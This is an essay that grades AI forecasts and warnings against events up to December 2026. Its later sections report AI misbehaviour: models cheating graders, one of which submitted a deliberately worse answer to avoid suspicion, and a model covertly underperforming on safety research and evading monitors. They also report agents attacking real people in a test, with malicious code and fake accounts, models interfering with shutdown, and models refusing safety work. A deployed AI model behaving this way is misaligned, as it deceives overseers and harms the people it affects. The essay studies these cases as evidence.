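The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Some participants had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which immediately raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because many people thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

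These forecasters were much more accurate than the XPT's superforecasters, but they were looking only one year ahead and had chosen to follow AI closely. They still expected barely half of the actual revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry. They predicted the technology better than its effects, as Wise found for much older forecasts.

### Sixty-nine predictions with a one-year deadline

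The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades the previous set. It has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half.

With half credit for partly correct predictions, those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75% and those about research scored 63%. Predictions about investment and geopolitics each scored only 38%, though there were just four of each. Several of the misses came true later. In 2018 Benaich's team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this did not happen until 2022.

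State of AI Report grades its own predictions and can be generous. It marked a prediction that local opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections as partly right before anyone had voted. It gave the same grade to a prediction that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump issued an order, but the Court made no such ruling. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were graded partly right, compared with eight of the 59 before them, so the strict hit rate, which excludes these partial grades, is the safer figure.

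### The forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of events. He had made some of the forecasts himself as a member of a forecasting panel in August 2025. The third row of the table uses the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

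| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, also above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours long (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
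| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last forecast was by far the worst. The surveyed researchers, who had all published at leading AI conferences, expected a wait of about 30 years, but the result came in less than two. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Todd, who follows AI for a living, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

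Some forecasts were too high or accurate. Todd expected $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Most forecasters predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Forecasters mainly underestimated what AI systems can do and how much people pay for them.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, tried a different format in January 2026. She made five pairs of forecasts, each with an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones.

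Cotra graded her predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, writing a simple visual novel. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, proving results good enough for a top mathematics journal, though it may not have written them up unaided. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests. Her impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But completing three easier tasks and one harder one, with four months left, is close to what her probabilities implied.

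Another of her January forecasts failed much more clearly. She had expected that by December AI agents would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. In March, she explained in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* why that forecast was already too low. METR's test had 19 tasks that would probably take a person more than eight hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

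### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right and lists the exceptions. He dated two events too late, which is unusual for a futurist. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI-written propaganda, which did not arrive.

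Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, so his praise is not independent. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* also grades the predictions, on much the same scale of correctness and difficulty that Arb Research used for the three novelists. The grader found them "generally very impressive", but spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

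The second scenario is easier to score because it contains far more numbers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI systems that take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but thought it would more likely than not come after 2027. Events could therefore happen later than in the scenario without contradicting their forecast.

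In February 2026 two of the co-authors compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expressed each result as a "pace of progress", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For a milestone with a date, this amounts to

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took

AI 2027 predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months rather than two, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

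Overall, they estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace they had forecast. The figure depends on the averaging method. When they first grouped the predictions by category, the various averages fell between 58% and 66%, but without grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. One result also depended on which forecast they used. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in their model but 0.66 times the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

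The scenario's most dramatic events begin in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 75%, they would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a longer delay than this simple calculation gives, because they thought companies' computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

They graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet with every prediction, and a score of 65% is not flattering. They also changed their forecasts in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling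 faster than they had thought. Their dates barely changed in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

### Behind schedule and five months ahead

In November 2026 the same group announced that one development, how much AI was speeding up AI research at that time, was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the 75% figure, which describes how far benchmarks, revenue and similar quantities had moved since April 2025. Those quantities could be behind the forecast while the research speedup was ahead of it.

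For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining test results, staffing, computing power and surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). In the scenario, AI does not speed up progress this much until five months later.

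In February Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed this quantity as behind schedule, so either it had risen very quickly or it was hard to measure, and both are plausible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. If AI causes 80% of a speed-up of 1.4, it contributes a speed-up of only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

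The new estimate was far higher than the group's own model had predicted. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They still changed their forecasts substantially, and all of them now expect an AI in 2027 that makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Their willingness to change their minds is a good sign, but if their model was so wrong about November, they have less reason to trust what it implies for next year.

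Others disagree about how far to follow them. Karthik Tadepalli first largely endorsed METR's findings, then argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He thinks the acceleration may come largely from more computing power for experiments, and that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other subjects, where data may be harder to get. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks that anyone surprised by METR's report should have changed their mind months earlier. These forecasts can be checked within 13 months.

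### Sceptics and company leaders

People who dismiss AI and people who sell it both make claims that can be checked. The fair way to grade each claim is to compare it, as stated, with what had happened by the date it gave. Most of the examples in the table come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*.

| Who | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
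| Aidan McLaughlin, AI researcher, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Did not happen; AI solved one nine months after the deadline |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, 2025 | By the end of 2025 no single system will do more than four of ten tasks set in a bet | Right |
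| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are likely within a year | Right, give or take a few months |
| Gary Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast about mathematics | "Pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| Julian Schrittwieser, AI researcher, 2025 | AI will work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Right, at least for software |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, in 2025 or "next year for sure" | Has not happened, with less than four weeks left |

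Marcus had a good record on what AI would fail to do by the end of 2025 and a poor one on mathematics in 2026. His correct forecast was much more useful than general doubt because it named several tasks and a date.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, has done much worse. Luu reviewed 26 of his predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and, according to *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, found one wrong prediction after another. In a November 2024 talk, for example, Zitron said Meta, Google and Microsoft were dying. He set no date, but in 2025 Meta had revenue of about $200 billion and Google's parent company about $400 billion, both records.

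In an essay quoted by a reader on Astral Codex Ten, Zitron also wrote that large language models "are not going to magically sprout new capabilities". The best score on FrontierMath has since risen from 2% to 94%. The same reader thought Zitron's claims about the companies' finances were much better supported. His warnings of a crash have been neither confirmed nor refuted, and they are hard to score because they give no date. A crash would not necessarily mean that the technology had failed, since investors in the 1840s lost money on railways that worked.

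Executives tend to predict the direction of AI progress correctly but expect it too soon. Amodei's claim about code had failed by September 2025. Taylor rejects the defence that AI was writing most of the lines, because line count is a poor measure of programming. A year later AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but Amodei's claim was broader than that. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. This adjustment works for Amodei but not for Musk, and like the allowance Kurzweil made for his own late predictions, it doesn't make a missed forecast correct.

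Anthropic's main forecast is nearly due. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics. AI has met that standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown that it can in most other fields.

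Taylor found that most of the predictions she graded for 2025 had overestimated AI, whereas Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated it. They drew on different forecasters. Taylor collected striking claims, and she points out that people who make such claims about the next year are usually excited about AI. Todd relied mainly on surveys and panels, where people who expect little from AI also have to give a number. Taylor's claims were also often about AI replacing workers or surpassing every human, while Todd's were mostly about benchmarks and revenue. Progress then sped up in 2026, which made some forecasts that had seemed reasonable a year earlier look too cautious.

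### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames two technical mistakes for most of his errors. The first was about which trend to extend. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Its researchers also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* recounts that this rested on only six data points. In August 2025 Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than before.

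The faster trend in time horizons continued, and by METR's revised estimate of early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year. Todd had often chosen a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, a cautious choice because short bursts of speed usually fade. Over 28 months, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises total growth from 16-fold to 128-fold.

The second mistake was about how benchmark scores rise. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% may expect it to keep gaining about two points at a time. But scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. If p is the share of problems solved, it is often the odds, p / (1 − p), that grow at a steady rate. Doubling the odds again and again from a score of 2% gives

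2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%

Each step is the same amount of progress, but the first adds two points to the score and the step from 40% adds 17. A forecaster who extrapolates in points will therefore guess far too low on a new, hard benchmark such as FrontierMath. The curve flattens again near the top, and some benchmarks contain faulty questions that no model can answer as intended. The 421 forecasters predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified, where scores had already passed 70% before the survey closed.

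Revenue forecasts failed for a different reason. The survey for 2025 gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion a year. But even tripling the correct figure, as many participants would have done, gives only $19 billion, when the outcome was $30 billion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows what they overlooked. OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. When two companies grow at different rates, the total speeds up as the faster one becomes a larger part of it. At the end of 2024 OpenAI's annualized revenue was $5.5 billion and Anthropic's $0.9 billion, so a forecaster who treated them separately would have calculated

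3.5 × $5.5 billion + 10 × $0.9 billion = $28 billion

This is close to the actual figure, which also included xAI. Nobody could be sure that Anthropic would grow tenfold again, but the calculation required only each company's existing trend.

Elaborate models can fail because of a single input. Cotra's 2020 report, known as "Bio Anchors", estimated when people could afford enough computing power to train an AI to do the work of a human brain. Her median date was around 2050. It is too early to judge that forecast, but one of her assumptions can already be checked. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two or three years. Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 16, while halving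 every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

Some readers on Astral Codex Ten suspected that if this number had been right, Cotra would have adjusted another to keep her forecast date respectable. Others replied that she had used the only study on the subject at the time. She had rounded its figure towards slower progress, but rounding it towards faster progress would still have given a date that now looks much too late.

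## Which warnings about AI have come due

Warnings about AI are harder to grade than forecasts of test scores, because few name a date and people sometimes act on them. A warning can be borne out, partly borne out or not borne out. It counts as possibly prevented if people acted against the harm and it did not happen, and as not yet testable if it has no date or its date has not arrived.

### The purpose put into the machine

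One of the earliest warnings that people can now check came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can work faster than people can follow, so people may not understand a mistake until it is too late to correct it. He concluded that anyone who uses a machine they can't stop in time should make sure the purpose they give it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

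He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. As evidence that machines could surprise their makers, he cited a checkers program that learned, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, to beat the person who had written it.

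Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of this kind, disagreed. In a reply published in *Science* that September (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified.

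*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's essay as the start of a decade of unease about intelligent machines. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, so it was easy to dismiss Wiener's warning as part of the general alarm about automation. Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments drafted in 1981, he wrote that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he badly underestimated them. The Pessimists Archive reached a similar verdict in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, which concludes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true".

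In 1981 there was little evidence either way, because few machines outside laboratories learned from experience. Today developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want honest, useful work, but the purpose they put into the machine is a high score.

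Models have cheated on tasks many times, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews several cases. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions on a task to learn about the hidden tests. METR also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. One of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models obtained answers it was not supposed to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

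Neither cheating nor good behaviour shows whether a model is guided by what its grader rewards. A model that cheats may just have learned a few tricks, and one that behaves well may be doing so only because the grader rewards it. To separate these possibilities, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing a world where the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents describing the reverse.

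Each copy then had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. The early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the gap came mostly from it becoming more honest after learning that honesty would score well.

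These were unfinished models with false beliefs, so the percentages do not apply to the products people use. But GPT-5.6 Sol was a finished model when it cheated. Wiener was right in his basic warning that a machine may pursue the purpose people state instead of the one they want. His larger fear, of a disaster that nobody can stop in time, is not yet testable.

Samuel was right in one sense, because people wrote the graders and chose the training, but that doesn't help if what they put in was not what they meant. He also wrote that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. That is no longer true in any useful sense, since nobody instructed the models to look for hidden tests. Wiener's point was not obvious to Samuel, who knew as much about learning machines as anyone at the time. It may seem obvious now, and Wiener admitted that it had already appeared in fairy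 tales about wishes.

### Crying wolf

Critics often say that people who warn about AI have already predicted several disasters that never came. They usually cite warnings about a 2019 language model and warnings in a 2023 open letter.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the full model too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It does not use the word "dangerous". OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged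 that other researchers could build the same thing. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers thought the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the full version scored 6.91, barely above the next largest version's 6.72. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

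The warning about GPT-2 has been borne out for language models in general, but not for GPT-2 itself. In May 2024 OpenAI reported shutting down five covert influence campaigns that were using its models, though none seemed to have reached many more people as a result. In a small experiment the same year, phishing emails written and personalized by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. Delaying GPT-2's release probably made little difference, because other groups were already building comparable models.

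*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, now has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". No company paused. The signatories did not predict a catastrophe by any particular date, so the lack of one since then does not contradict the letter.

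Critics reasonably argue that the call for an immediate worldwide halt implied a near danger, since people don't usually demand such a step over a remote one. Companies have now released models far stronger than GPT-4 for years without a catastrophe. Some proposed rules also look too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, recommended heavy requirements for models above a computing-power threshold that Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. But proposing a safeguard against a disaster is not the same as predicting one, because people also guard against disasters they think are unlikely.

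Critics have also accused Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, of raising false alarms. In 2023 he estimated that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so the absence of such AI wouldn't prove him wrong until 2043.

Some predictions of doom did fail. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalls a 1999 forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and cause human extinction by default. He was about 20 at the time and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The forecast was about nanotechnology, not AI, but it fairly counts against his judgement of dates. He and his colleagues also guessed that their own AI would surpass people around 2008 or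 2010, though they called this "only a guess".

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who exaggerate how close powerful AI is have drawn attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography, and that the public may ignore a later warning that deserves attention. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first claim in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction from AI made participants worry more about it, but did not make them worry less about present harms. It remains possible that people will stop listening to warnings.

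### Misuse and lost jobs

Warnings about misuse and jobs more often come with dates. The table grades each one as of December 2026.

| Warning | Who and when | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI will do better within five years, or perhaps ten | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Not borne out |
| Within two to three years, AI could let many more people carry out large biological attacks | Dario Amodei, July 2023 | Possibly prevented |
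| AI will be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which may have strange results | Sam Altman, October 2023 | Partly borne out |
| False information, including AI fakes, may undermine newly elected governments within two years | World Economic Forum, January 2024 | Not borne out for AI fakes |
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, January 2024 | Partly borne out |
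| There may be little need for call centres in as soon as a year | K. Krithivasan, head of Tata Consultancy Services, April 2024 | Not borne out |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Not yet testable |

People made deepfakes, realistic fake recordings and images, during the 2024 elections. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections. Romania annulled a presidential vote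 that December over an alleged covert campaign on TikTok, not mainly over deepfakes.

Prevention explains only a little of this. OpenAI refused about 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the election, but anyone could download other image generators without such limits. The more common harm was sexual, and it had been visible for years. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic, nearly all of them made without the consent of the women they showed.

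Persuasion is the clearest case of a warning that was right about what AI could do but whose predicted effects have not yet appeared. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler danger that many people fear, a chatbot that quietly shifts its users' opinions over months. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. But open persuasion requires people to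 discuss politics with a chatbot, which few do unless a researcher or campaign asks them to.

The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from the companies whose models criminals and spies use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. That supports the warning about impact, but the warning about volume is much harder to check because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

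Amodei's warning to a US Senate committee about biological attacks meets two of the three conditions for a self-defeating warning, because companies acted and did so in response to this danger. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic scientific training. The third condition is unproven, since nobody has shown that an attack would otherwise have happened. No such attack is publicly known, even though people could use freely available models that had weaker safeguards and were only months behind the best. As with the countries that did little about the millennium bug, this suggests that the danger was less immediate than the warning implied. But the evidence is weak, because Amodei warned of a risk, and a rare event may not happen within a few years even if the risk is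 real.

Warnings about job losses have mostly come too soon. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists than it had when Hinton made his remark about them in 2016. Software had become good at reading some scans, but radiologists do much other work, and cheaper scans led doctors to order more. Hinton had treated the job as a single task, a common mistake in predictions about automation, and he said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly.

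Call centres have begun to shrink, though much more slowly than Krithivasan suggested. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). That count includes other outsourced office work, so it may not conflict with Revelio's figure.

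Amodei's forecast about office work runs until May 2030. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* marked it as 20% realized in February 2026, but a score given nine months into a five-year forecast means little. Economists at Stanford University found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other jobs since late 2022. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back, so AI may account for only part of the fall. Overall employment has shown no large effect. If Amodei is right, damage to entry-level jobs will have to become unmistakable within the next three years.

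### What models did unasked

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic warned that future models might hide their abilities or quietly undermine the people relying on them. They thought models at the time were too weak for this to matter much.

The first results were reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often openly refused to take part.

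Seven months after that report, OpenAI found the covert version in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026). On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect it.

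This bears out the warning that models might secretly underperform, though apparently not for the reason people feared most. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Hidden bad work is still a problem, whatever the motive, for anyone relying on a model to do safety research.

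A more alarming case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

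AISI tested the models under unusually permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake in the set-up left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It also reports that the testers had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. AISI had thought models with safety training did not need such instructions.

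Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI's researchers replayed the situation and told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This result, which AISI reported in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* on its *Blog*, counts against the defence that the model took everything for an exercise. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Much as in Wiener's bottle factory, the model kept pursuing the goal it had been given, past limits that its makers thought it understood, and people found out only afterwards.

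Companies have also found such problems in their own daily work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model employees were using for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, then restored it for limited use with closer monitoring. People had warned that models would take harmful actions nobody had asked for and that standard tests would miss some of them. Both warnings have come true, though the damage so far has been small.

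### The claim about extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They gave no date or probability. The danger is supposed to come from systems more capable than any that exist, so neither fake videos, lost jobs and cheating models nor the survival of humanity since 2023 shows whether the warning was right.

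The argument behind the claim leads to predictions that people can check earlier. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out part of it in 2008, when he argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal.

| Intermediate prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work | True of mathematics, not yet shown in most fields |
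| Training will give models aims that their developers did not intend | Good evidence, mostly from tests |
| Models will behave better when they think someone is checking | Some evidence |
| Models will resist being switched off | Weak evidence from artificial tests |
| Safety training will fall behind as models become more capable | Mixed |
| Models will pursue aims of their own over long periods, across many tasks | No good evidence |

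The evidence about shutdown comes mainly from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. In 2025 the group gave OpenAI's o3 a series of problems to solve and told it to allow itself to be shut down while working on them. The model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. It may have been trying only to finish the problems. That would still fit Omohundro's argument that an AI would resist shutdown to achieve some other goal, but a habit of finishing tasks is very different from a plan to survive.

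The evidence on safety training conflicts because models differ. GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed where its predecessor had not, which looks like a step backwards. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when AISI gave them the situation from its July test. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of this apparent improvement would carry over to real work.

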